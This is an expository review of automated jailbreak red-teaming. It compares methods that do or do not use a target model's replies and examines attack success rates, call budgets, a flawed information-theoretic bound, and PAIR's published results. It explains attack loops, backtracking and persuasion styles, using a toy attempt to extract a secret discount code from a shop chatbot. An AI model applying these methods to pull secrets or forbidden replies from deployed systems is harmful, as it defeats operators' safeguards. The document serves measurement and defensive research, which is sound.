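# Refining fresh prompts versus adapting within a conversation in automated red-teaming

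## Two ways an attacker can use a model's replies

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find inputs that make it break its rules. A language model's rules might forbid helping with a crime, disclosing private data, or obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. An input that gets a model to give a forbidden answer is called a jailbreak.

Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually a second language model, to write the attacks, mainly to reduce cost. Human testers are inventive, but *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that they are expensive and that crowdsourced testers often fall back on templates, which limits the range of attacks they try.

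A single transcript in which the model breaks a rule proves that a weakness exists, and engineers can start fixing it. But researchers increasingly turn red-teaming results into rates and use them to claim that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims, because the rates being compared measure different things.

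Nearly every set-up has the same three parts. The attacker is the model or program that writes the test messages. The target is the model under test. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether a reply counts as a success. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an uncensored model as the attacker, three of Anthropic's Claude models as targets, and a panel of five models from five vendors as the judge. A reply counted as a success only if four of the five agreed.

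Some set-ups, including Franco's, have a quick judge that scores replies while the attack is running and a stricter one, in Franco's case a panel, that settles the final count. The two can disagree badly. When Franco ran PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, against Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the quick judge had flagged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time under a language model that read the replies for content. On one target, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

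The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once within its budget. The natural unit for the budget is the target call, meaning one reply from the target.

### Who remembers the earlier attempts

After two failed attempts, an attacker may or may not use the target's replies to write a third. Separately, the target's context, the text it reads before replying, may or may not still include those two exchanges. These choices are independent because a language model "remembers" an earlier turn only if the text of that turn is in its context, and whoever runs the test can keep or remove that text regardless of what the attacker keeps in its own records. This gives four combinations.

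| | Target keeps no earlier turns | Target keeps the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker ignores earlier replies** | Repeated sampling | Planned conversation |
| **Attacker uses earlier replies** | Fresh-prompt search | In-conversation adaptation |

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant whose instructions contain a made-up discount code, TULIP15, and an order not to give it out. The attacker wants the code, and the judge is a simple rule that searches each reply for the string TULIP15. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a security benchmark with a similar test, in which an assistant must keep a referral code out of the replies it drafts. A refusal can still leak the code, as in "I can't share TULIP15", and Jain and colleagues warn that their automatic checks can miss such leaks.

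Under repeated sampling, the attacker asks for the code outright in three separate sessions, using the same wording each time. On the third try, the target receives a single message, as if from a new customer, and the attacker has used nothing from the two refusals. The outcome can change only by chance, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and the same question can get a different answer. The attack can still work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the model Llama 2. None succeeded with one try per request. With 100 tries per request, half did, according to the judge that assessed the content of the replies.

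In fresh-prompt search the attacker also opens a new session each time, but it reads the earlier replies before writing the next prompt. Suppose the bot answers the first request by explaining that codes are for newsletter subscribers, and answers the second, from a supposed subscriber, by asking for an order number. The attacker uses both prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts to write a third prompt that deals with both objections. The target sees only that prompt, with no record of its refusals or of any friendly chat, so the whole attack has to fit in one message.

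In a planned conversation, the attacker writes all three messages before the session starts: a question about current offers, a question about how codes work at the checkout, and then the request for the code. When the third message arrives, the target has the first two questions and its own answers in context, so the request may look like a natural next step. The attacker doesn't read those answers, so the third message stays the same even if the target said in its second reply that it never discusses codes.

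With in-conversation adaptation, the attacker sends all its messages in one session and writes each one after reading the previous reply. Suppose the target's second reply mentions a spring offer for returning customers. The attacker builds its third message on that offer, and the target's earlier statement is in the context when it answers. Having earlier replies in the context may help the attacker if the target has already half agreed to something, but it may also hurt, because an earlier refusal stays there too.

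### Why "multi-turn" is ambiguous

The term "multi-turn" causes a lot of confusion because it can describe either of the two methods that use feedback. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the standard example. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran the attacker as a chat, so it has its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores in its context. The target, however, "responds without context or history". The attacker's log therefore shows one long dialogue, even though the target receives each prompt as a separate conversation.

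Jain and colleagues put "Multi-Turn" in the subtitle of their benchmark, although by default each of its rounds (up to 15) goes to a fresh session of the target. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reserve the word for attacks in which the target does see the conversation so far. They write this as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the target, qₜ is the attacker's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ is the record of every message and reply before that turn. For PAIR the record exists, but only the attacker gets to read it; on the target's side the equation shrinks to rₜ = M(qₜ). *Building Safe GenAI Applications* avoids the problem by adding a third label, "iterative", between single-turn and multi-turn, and PAIR goes there.

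*SEMA-Auto* (2026) separates static attacks, whose messages are all fixed before the session starts, from interactive ones, where the attacker writes each message after reading the previous replies. By this definition, a single prompt is a static attack with one turn. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for conversations but call the two types offline and online.

### Backtracking and restarts

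Real attacks don't always fit into one of the four boxes. Many conversation attacks can backtrack, which means deleting the last exchange from the target's context and trying another message there. This is easy for a tester who sends the model the whole transcript with every request, since the tester can leave an exchange out. In the shop example, the bot refuses the third message. The attacker deletes both the message and the refusal, then sends a different third message. The target's context still contains the two pleasant exchanges about offers but not the refusal, which the attacker has read and can work around. At that turn, the attacker is doing fresh-prompt search with the earlier conversation as a fixed prefix.

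A restart goes further, because the attacker drops the conversation and opens a new one. It may change its plan, and it may use what it learned from the old conversation. Of the five conversation attacks that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly when a conversation is getting nowhere, and X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy. Crescendo, which moves in small steps from innocent questions to a forbidden one, uses the target's refusals to guide its retries.

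So most of these methods are hybrids. When one succeeds, the success alone does not show whether it resulted from the target's memory of the conversation or from the attacker's ability to retry the same turn.

### Attempts, conversations and target calls

Backtracking also makes attacks hard to count. A finished transcript with five turns may have taken fifteen target calls, because each of the ten deleted exchanges also used a call. The count can be ambiguous even without backtracking. If the attacker holds three conversations with the shop's bot and sends five messages in each, it makes fifteen target calls, which some people would count as three attempts and others as fifteen.

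Franco's study counts attempts differently for different attacks. One attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, grows a branching set of candidate prompts and discards the weak ones. The study counts the entire search for one request as one attempt, however many replies it used, so 7,826 requests give 7,826 attempts. Another attack applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, to each request. Each disguise counts as its own attempt, so the same requests give 46,956 attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the disguises succeeded 80 times, or 0.17% of attempts. If each success had been on a different request, the rate per request would have been about 1%, which is six times the printed figure but still far below the 8.5% for the tree search.

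Chao and colleagues count queries to the target, which is much easier to interpret. They run 30 parallel streams of up to three prompts each, so they make at most 90 target calls per request. This count leaves out the computing time used by the attacker and the judge. It also doesn't reflect that a reply late in a long conversation takes more computation than a reply to a single prompt, because the target has more text to process. But target calls are the one resource that all four methods have to use. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, add a practical reason to count them: every call to a live system gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and step in.

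### Why a success rate needs a budget

Ordinary ASR counts a success on the first call the same as a success after hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name is also misleading, since the figure is usually the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The two can differ widely, and Anthropic gives both in the 2026 system card (a published account of a model's safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios to slip hidden instructions to coding agents. Against one of the models in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios (17.5%).

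The arithmetic behind this is short. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues work through the case of p = 1%. A single try succeeds 1% of the time, and at least one of 90 tries, which is PAIR's budget, succeeds about 60% of the time. An attacker could therefore go from 1% to 60% without learning anything between calls. The formula is only a guide because real requests are not all equally hard. Applied to the 0.3% for Sonnet 5, it predicts that attacks would succeed in roughly 45% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The true figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

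Changing the number of replies each attack can use can even reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt with DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed science-fiction template. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies and DeepInception could use one. It trailed by 50 points when each could use at most five. The second comparison also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the cap on replies may not explain the whole change.

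An attack success rate (ASR) is much more informative when it is reported with the attacker's budget. ASR@B is the success rate when the attacker may make at most B calls to the target per request. Jain and colleagues report rates of this kind from a single set of recorded attacks on three commercial models. Depending on the target, the attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases in the first round and in 7.9 to 16.8% within 15 rounds. Some of that increase may come from reading the target's replies, and some from having 14 more tries.

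Repeated sampling is the obvious baseline for telling these apart, and it is harder to beat than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies unusually random. On 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though under a different judge, and many of the others did much worse. The test was easy, since a single plain try already succeeded on 31% of the requests and many of them were not clearly harmful. Still, an attacker that reads the replies needs to beat plain repetition at the same number of target calls before any of its success can be attributed to reading them.

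## What theory says feedback can be worth

### What repetition achieves by itself

An attacker can often succeed without reading any replies. If each call independently has a success chance of p = 5%, the retry formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives a 64% chance of at least one success in k = 20 calls.

That figure holds only if all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that p is 10% for half of them and 0 for the other half. The average is still 5%, but 20 calls break 88% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall.

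Real requests usually vary in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at math problems and at jailbreaks. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many requests can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because the hardest requests make up more and more of what is left. For instance, if success chances ran evenly from 0 to 100%, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts would leave 10% and 99 would leave 1%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real jailbreak curves follow a clean power law, but it also starts from unequal success chances. Because plain repetition also gives a success curve that climbs quickly and then flattens, that shape doesn't show that an attacker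 learned fast and then ran out of ideas.

The formula also requires attempts that differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a condition in its own experiments where they didn't. Each request had only one wording, and the target ran with its deliberate randomness switched off, so 100 calls made nearly the same attempt 100 times. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of calls.

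A conversation uses several calls, so it has to clear a higher bar than a single prompt. Five separate calls at 5% all fail with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so at least one succeeds 22.6% of the time. A five-turn conversation must therefore succeed 22.6% of the time just to match them. The same calculation gives these break-even rates:

| Success chance of one separate call | Five-turn conversation must reach | Ten-turn conversation must reach |
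|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% |

Conversations look best on requests that single prompts almost never break. If a single prompt has no chance of success, any success in conversation is a gain. Stopping early also lowers the success rate that conversations need to break even, because they use fewer calls. In most interactive attacks, according to *SEMA-Auto*, an evaluator scores every reply and ends the session at the first success. If conversations with a five-turn limit last three calls on average, the break-even rate at p = 5% is roughly 14%.

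### Why feedback cannot hurt an ideal attacker

An ideal attacker that sees the target's replies does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore the replies and use any strategy available without them. This holds for any budget B, as long as both attackers face the same target and judge.

A similar argument covers conversations. An attacker that may restart at will can open a new conversation for every prompt, which is exactly fresh-prompt search and costs the same number of target calls. For ideal attackers, then:

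ASR@B of repeated sampling ≤ ASR@B of fresh-prompt search ≤ ASR@B of in-conversation adaptation with restarts

Without restarts or backtracking, the second inequality can fail because the first refusal stays in the target's context. Every later prompt then goes to a target that has already refused the attacker.

The argument doesn't establish how large the gain is, and it can be zero. Suppose the attacker learns only whether each prompt succeeded. It stops at the first success, so whenever it writes another prompt, it knows only that all the earlier ones failed. It could have written the whole list in advance on that assumption. Within a single request, this feedback therefore only tells the attacker when to stop. Any further value has to come from differences among the failed replies.

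Those differences can save an attacker many calls. Suppose that exactly one of 100 possible prompts gets the discount code out of the shop's bot. If every refusal is the same, an attacker with five calls succeeds 5% of the time. If the bot asks for an order number in its first refusal, and the attacker can tell from this which prompt will work, two calls are enough.

### Why real attackers can do worse

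The dominance argument holds only if the attacker knows when to ignore a reply. Real attackers are usually language models, and they can fixate on a misleading hint or keep rewording an idea that has already failed. PAIR, for example, performs worse at great depth. In a conversation, a clumsy early message can also provoke a refusal that makes later turns harder.

Errors by the quick judge cause another kind of loss. If it mistakes a harmless reply for a success, the attack stops with calls left unused. Repeated sampling with the same judge has this problem too, but an attacker that uses the judge's scores to write its next prompt can also drift toward replies that only look like successes.

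*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests that current attackers gain little from long refinement. With Tree of Attacks with Pruning, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, when the attacker had little or no feedback to learn from. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which has no refinement steps. The early successes are limited evidence, since easy requests tend to succeed first even when an attacker just repeats the same attack. The PAP result is stronger evidence, although PAP differs from the other attacks in much more than its use of feedback.

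### An attempt to measure feedback in bits

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to quantify how much a target's replies help an attacker. The attacker wants to learn a hidden property T, such as whether an attack will work or what the target's secret instructions are. Z is everything the attacker observes after one query. It always includes the text of the reply, and it may include the model's visible reasoning or its logits, the scores that determine each word's probability. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much one observation reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

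Their main theorem states that any attacker, including one that adapts each query to earlier replies, needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries to bring its error rate down to ε. Here I is the leak from the most revealing prompt available. For a 1% error rate, log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so a leak of 0.1 bits per query would mean at least 66 queries. Doubling the leak would halve the number.

They also show that an attacker could get close to this minimum with a sequential probability ratio test, a standard statistical method. The attacker starts with two equally likely hypotheses about T. After each reply, it calculates how much more likely that reply is under one hypothesis than under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. It stops when the total is far enough from zero to keep the error rate below ε. They calculate that this takes about log(1/ε)/I queries on average,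 plus a constant.

### The lower bound fails a simple test

Suppose T is a yes-or-no property with both answers equally likely, and one reply reveals it without error. Then I = 1 bit, and the attacker knows the answer after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for a 1% error rate.

The counterexample also holds when replies are imperfect. If the reply is wrong once in 1,000 times, I is 0.989 bits. One query then gives an error rate of 0.1%, but the formula still gives a minimum of 6.7 queries for an error rate of 1%.

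The mistake comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the error rate of a guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no property it gives

N · I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T, at most 1 bit, and h(ε) is the uncertainty about an event that has probability ε. At a 1% error rate, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin point out that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), which is true for error rates below one half. They then conclude that N · I must be at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow. Fano's inequality supports a minimum of only 0.92/I queries, about a seventh of their figure, and the minimum never rises above 1/I however small the error rate.

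A subtler problem is that the proof assumes no reply can reveal more on average, after earlier replies, than the reply to the best opening query. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be A1, A2, B1 or B2. The attacker can ask "A or B?", which gets a correct answer 70% of the time, or ask about one value, such as "Is it A1?", which always gets a correct answer. As an opening question, "Is it A1?" reveals 0.81 bits, the most of any available question. After the answer "A", it reveals 0.93 bits, as does "Is it B1?" after the answer "B". The proof can be repaired by letting I stand for the most that a reply could reveal at any stage of the attack.

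The formula is better justified for long secrets. If T has K equally likely values and the replies are independent once T is given, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1)/I queries. If the attacker knows that the shop's code has five letters followed by two digits, about 1.2 billion codes are possible. If each reply leaks half a bit, learning the code with a 1% error rate takes at least 58 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin note that this version implies their log₂(1/ε)/I formula only when K is large enough. At a 1% error rate, K must be at least 211, but a jailbreak has only two possible outcomes, success or failure.

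Their calculation for the sequential test also uses I for a different quantity, which the appendix defines as the average log-likelihood ratio, the evidence that one reply adds on average. For the reply that is wrong once in 1,000 times, this is 9.9 bits, ten times the mutual information. Dividing 6.6 by 9.9 gives less than one, which correctly implies that a single query is enough. Dividing log(1/ε) by the evidence per reply is therefore a sensible guide to how long a noisy test takes.

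MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, presents the formula as a way to decide how much a service can reveal under a given rate limit. If these errors make the calculated minimum number of queries too high, the rate limit will look safer than it is.

### Learning about a target and breaking it

Even a repaired theorem would only cover guessing T correctly, whereas a jailbreaker wants a forbidden reply. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) draws this distinction between attackers who infer hidden information and attackers who force a particular output. An attacker that is 99% sure the target will refuse has a low error rate but hasn't jailbroken it. Another attacker might succeed by luck on its first prompt without learning anything. A lower bound on the queries needed to learn T is therefore not a lower bound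 on the queries needed to jailbreak the target.

The same confusion affects a further claim, that the number of queries needed changes sharply once replies leak anything useful. Kaneko and Baldwin put this number at roughly 1/ε when replies leak almost nothing and at log(1/ε) when they leak some fixed amount. But repeated sampling already scales logarithmically, even though the attacker reads no replies. At p = 5%, it takes 90 calls to reduce the chance of failure to 1% and 135 to reduce it to 0.1%. Scaling of about 1/ε can arise just because requests differ in difficulty, as in the example where 99 calls leave 1% of requests unbroken.

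### What the experiments show

Kaneko and Baldwin's data are more useful than their proof. They attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, or recover text they had trained it to forget. Two of the methods, PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), were adaptive. GCG edits a string at the end of the prompt piece by piece to make acceptance more likely than refusal. The non-adaptive method paraphrased the request until a version worked. Each method had a limit of 2,000 queries.

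Successful attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when it also saw logits, and a few dozen when it saw the model's full reasoning. The researchers then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, the points should fall on a line with a slope of −1. The average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to +0.26 for paraphrasing.

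The slopes are consistent with informative replies saving queries, but they can't confirm the theorem. The disputed factor, log₂(1/ε), only shifts the line up or down, so a correct bound proportional to 1/I would fit the same slope. The flat slopes for paraphrasing are also partly a result of the setup, since showing logits to an attacker that ignores them can't change how many queries it needs.

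Comparing PAIR with paraphrasing doesn't isolate feedback either. PAIR asks its attacker for wording that will avoid a refusal, while the paraphraser only has to preserve the meaning, so PAIR might do better even without reading replies. The comparison between levels of disclosure is cleaner because the attack methods stay the same, but to get visible reasoning from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models, the researchers told them to think step by step, which changes how the target behaves as well as what the attacker sees. GCG also has to estimate word probabilities by sampling when it can't see logits, so some of the saving from seeing them may come from skipping the sampling.

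Still, the drop from about a thousand queries to a few dozen is so large that these side effects probably don't explain all of it. Detailed replies can probably save a fresh-prompt attacker many queries. It is unclear how much an ordinary refusal helps, because even the condition with the least disclosure gave the adaptive attacks the text of the answers.

### Targets that change during a dialogue

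Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem uses the following model of a reply:

Zₙ = g(Xₙ, T, Uₙ)

In fresh-prompt search, the target's reply depends on the current prompt Xₙ, the fixed property T and fresh randomness Uₙ. The attacker can use earlier replies to choose Xₙ, but the target has no record of them. In Zhang and colleagues' model of a conversation, each reply also depends on the whole dialogue so far.

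One could try to close the gap by treating the whole transcript as part of Xₙ. This works when T is a fixed secret, such as the discount code, which stays the same whatever the attacker says. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, analyze such attacks, where replies depend on the dialogue history. If the secret holds H bits of uncertainty and each answer reveals b bits, the attacker needs about H/b questions. In one case study, about n yes-or-no questions extracted an n-bit secret more than 99% of the time.

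Whether the target will comply is a different kind of property, because the conversation can change it. A bot may grant a request in the fifth message that it would have refused in the first. A suspicious question may also make it stop cooperating when it might otherwise have granted the request. A theory of in-conversation adaptation therefore has to cover how messages change the target's later behavior as well as what they reveal about the target.

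### Reachable outputs

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, to prompting. They treat the text in the model's context as the state of the system and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a user adds as the control input. An output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt makes the model produce it. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of test cases if prompts of at most k tokens reach the desired output in all but a fraction ε of the cases.

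The researchers tested this on the smallest possible output, a single next token. They started with short passages from Wikipedia and used optimization programs to search for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen token next. On three models, the searches reached the true next token more than 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model rated most likely at least 85% of the time. When the researchers picked target tokens evenly from the whole likelihood ranking, the figure for Falcon-7B was 46%. These figures are minimums, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. Adding a few tokens could also make some of the least likely outputs the most likely. An attacker may therefore be able to get a reply that has a low probability under ordinary prompts.

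Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a control input can change the output of a single attention layer, the component of a model that moves information between tokens. If the existing text pulls the layer's output too far from the desired one, no control input of k tokens can correct it. The amount that the input can correct grows in proportion to k. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, and they left longer outputs and chatbot dialogues to future work.

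Reachability concerns only whether a suitable prompt exists, not how many target calls an attacker would need to find one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies a bounded version of the concept to harmful replies from open models and warns that its probabilities depend on the judge models it used.

### What closing the loop adds

Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, where the inputs are fixed in advance, from closed-loop control, where each input depends on what the system has just done. A planned conversation is open-loop, and one that adapts to the target's replies is closed-loop.

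If a target has no randomness, an attacker who uses feedback can't achieve anything that a fixed sequence of messages couldn't. Suppose an adaptive attacker succeeds after five messages. Anyone who sends the same five messages to the same target in a new conversation will get the same replies and the same success. Feedback can only help the attacker find those messages with fewer calls.

When the target's replies are random, feedback can also raise the chance of success within a single conversation. Suppose the shop's bot mentions a student offer half the time and an offer for returning customers the other half. A third message that builds on the offer the bot has just mentioned gets the code 24% of the time, and one that builds on the other offer never works. An attacker that reads the reply therefore succeeds 24% of the time, compared with 12% for one that fixes its third message in advance.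 Three separate calls at 5% each would succeed 14.3% of the time, so the fixed message does worse than those.

Researchers have since extended the control framework to several turns. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes an earlier attempt from 2023, which treated multi-round prompting as an optimal control problem, as conceptual and closer to open-loop control. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the closed loop explicitly:

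aₙ = Φ(cₙ),  cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ),  ζₙ = Γ(aₙ)

In a red-teaming test, cₙ would be the context at step n, aₙ the target's reply, ζₙ the judge's score for that reply, and ιₙ the attacker's next message. The function Φ produces the reply, Γ scores it, and ψ adds the reply and the new message to the context. This model includes a changing state, which Kaneko and Baldwin's lacks, but it doesn't yet give a formula for how many calls feedback saves.

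*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates which outcomes are reachable after a given number of turns by sampling many conversations and recording where they end. With only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, 368 sampled conversations are enough to detect, with 95% confidence, any outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. The calculation is essentially the retry formula in reverse. The guarantee holds only for the way the tester chose the messages, so 368 safe endings are little evidence of safety against an attacker that chooses its messages more cleverly.

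They also tested feedback directly on a harmless task, writing a story with a requested level of formality. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message stating whether the story was too formal or too informal, with the requested and measured scores. Over five turns, the tester could reliably obtain a wider range of formality levels, but none of the three small models covered the full range unless the first message included examples. One turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples for two of the models, and worse for the third. The models also tended to overshoot the requested level instead of settling on it, even though the feedback showed exactly how far off they were.

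## How fresh-prompt search works and what its own tests show

PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, both from late 2023, are the best-known fresh-prompt search methods. Their published tests provide considerable evidence about how much the target's replies help, although the researchers ran most of them to answer other questions.

### PAIR step by step

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR as a loop:

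1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target, which sees only that prompt, replies.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply together: 1 for a jailbreak, 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1, the search stops. After a 0, the prompt, the reply and the score join the attacker's history, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

Before the loop starts, the attacker receives the goal, a few worked examples and one of three persuasion styles: role-play, logical argument or appeal to authority. With each prompt, it also writes a short "improvement" note about the last reply and what to change. In the discount-code example, the shop's bot might ask for an order number. The judge would find no TULIP15 in the reply and score it 0, and the attacker would note that its next prompt should offer proof of purchase.

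Chao and colleagues call one such loop a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with up to K prompts, so a search makes at most N × K target calls. A large K suits tasks that need long refinement, but Chao and colleagues found that broad, shallow searches with a large N worked better. They settled on N = 30 and K = 3, which gives the limit of 90 calls.

With these settings, PAIR makes fairly limited use of feedback. Each stream keeps its own history, so no prompt can draw on more than two earlier replies. If a search runs to the limit, 30 of its 90 prompts are opening prompts, which the attacker writes before it receives any reply from the target.

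The targets ran with their randomness switched off, so the variety came from the attacker, which ran with its randomness on.

### The results from 2023–24

The July 2024 version of the paper covers seven models, all now old. The test set was JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests. The attacker was the open model Mixtral 8x7B, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The last column below also counts failed searches, at 90 calls each.

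| Target | Success rate | Calls per successful search | All calls divided by successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | – |

The two columns of calls differ so much because the paper's "queries per success" is an average over successful searches only. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took about 1,140 calls, and the 52 failures would have taken another 4,680. An attacker who wanted one jailbreak of GPT-4, and didn't know in advance which requests would work, should have expected to need about 121 calls, not 24. The paper's average is most misleading for the hardest targets. Claude-1's average of 13.7 calls, which is close to Vicuna's, covers only three successes out of 100.

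The "twenty queries" in the paper's title also refers to successful searches. On JailbreakBench, the search used fewer than 20 queries per success only against Vicuna and Claude-1. On 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, it did so against five of the seven models.

Even with the failures included, PAIR used far fewer queries than GCG, the main automated attack of the time. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2. GCG also needs access to the model's internals, so Chao and colleagues couldn't run it on the commercial models.

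More recent targets are harder to jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that PAIR, with a similar limit of 96 calls, succeeded in 7.7% of 4,346 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, though the judge was stricter.

### What PAIR's own tests show about feedback

Chao and colleagues' measurements suggest that interaction between attacker and target plays a smaller role in PAIR than they claim. They write that PAIR "critically relies on the back-and-forth conversational interaction" between the two.

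When PAIR's streams on Vicuna ran to a depth of 12, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second prompt, and further steps added less and less. At depths beyond 50, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. The 2026 tests on Claude Opus 4.8 allowed 12 prompts per stream, and PAIR's successes were still concentrated in the first two.

A success on the first prompt uses no feedback, and a success on the second uses feedback from only one reply. The average of 10.0 calls on Vicuna also suggests that few successes involved long refinement. If all 30 opening prompts are counted before any second prompt, at least two thirds of the successes must have come from opening prompts, since otherwise the average would be above 10. If calls are counted stream by stream, ten calls cover just over three short streams.

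Early success is still weak evidence that the later steps are useless, because the easy requests drop out first and the later prompts face a harder set, as with the tree search results in the previous section. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, points out that Chao and colleagues didn't compare refinement with repeated opening prompts. In the Google paper's own similar attack, repeating the first step worked better than ten adaptive steps.

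One of PAIR's ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, left out the improvement notes. PAIR then broke 87% of the requests on Vicuna, compared with 93% for the default version. Chao and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning about improvements helps the search. But the default version scored 88% in the main results with the same attacker and target, and a six-point drop is weak evidence when two runs of the default differ by five. The ablation also kept the target's replies in the attacker's history, so it removed the commentary on the feedback but not the feedback itself.

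Changes unrelated to the replies made a bigger difference. Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate to 76%. Using GPT-3.5 as the attacker instead of Mixtral lowered it from 88% to 69%, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training was part of the reason. The persuasion style also mattered, with role-play accounting for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

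Of the prompts that broke GPT-4, 71% also broke Vicuna and 65% broke GPT-3.5, with no further refinement. This is another hint that the attacker did not fit its prompts closely to GPT-4's particular objections. If it had, I would be surprised to see so many prompts carry over.

 That said, the requests that GPT-4 gave in to may simply have been easy ones.

### A 2026 study of templates and depth

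Running 30 streams at once makes it hard to see what refinement does within any one of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with a single stream in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tried each of the three persuasion styles, which they call templates, at depths of one, two and three prompts. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B, the targets were two small open models, and the test set was 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection.

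| | Mistral-7B, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Qwen3-0.6B, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three templates | 20% | 40% | 59% | 31% | 57% | 67% |
| Best template | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| At least one template succeeds | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

They mainly propose a change in reporting. A paper that tested only the best setting on Mistral-7B would report 69%, while the average over all nine settings was 39.7%. They suggest publishing this gap as a fraction of the best result, (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425, along with the percentage of requests that at least one setting breaks. That percentage was 88% or more on both models, because different templates broke different requests.

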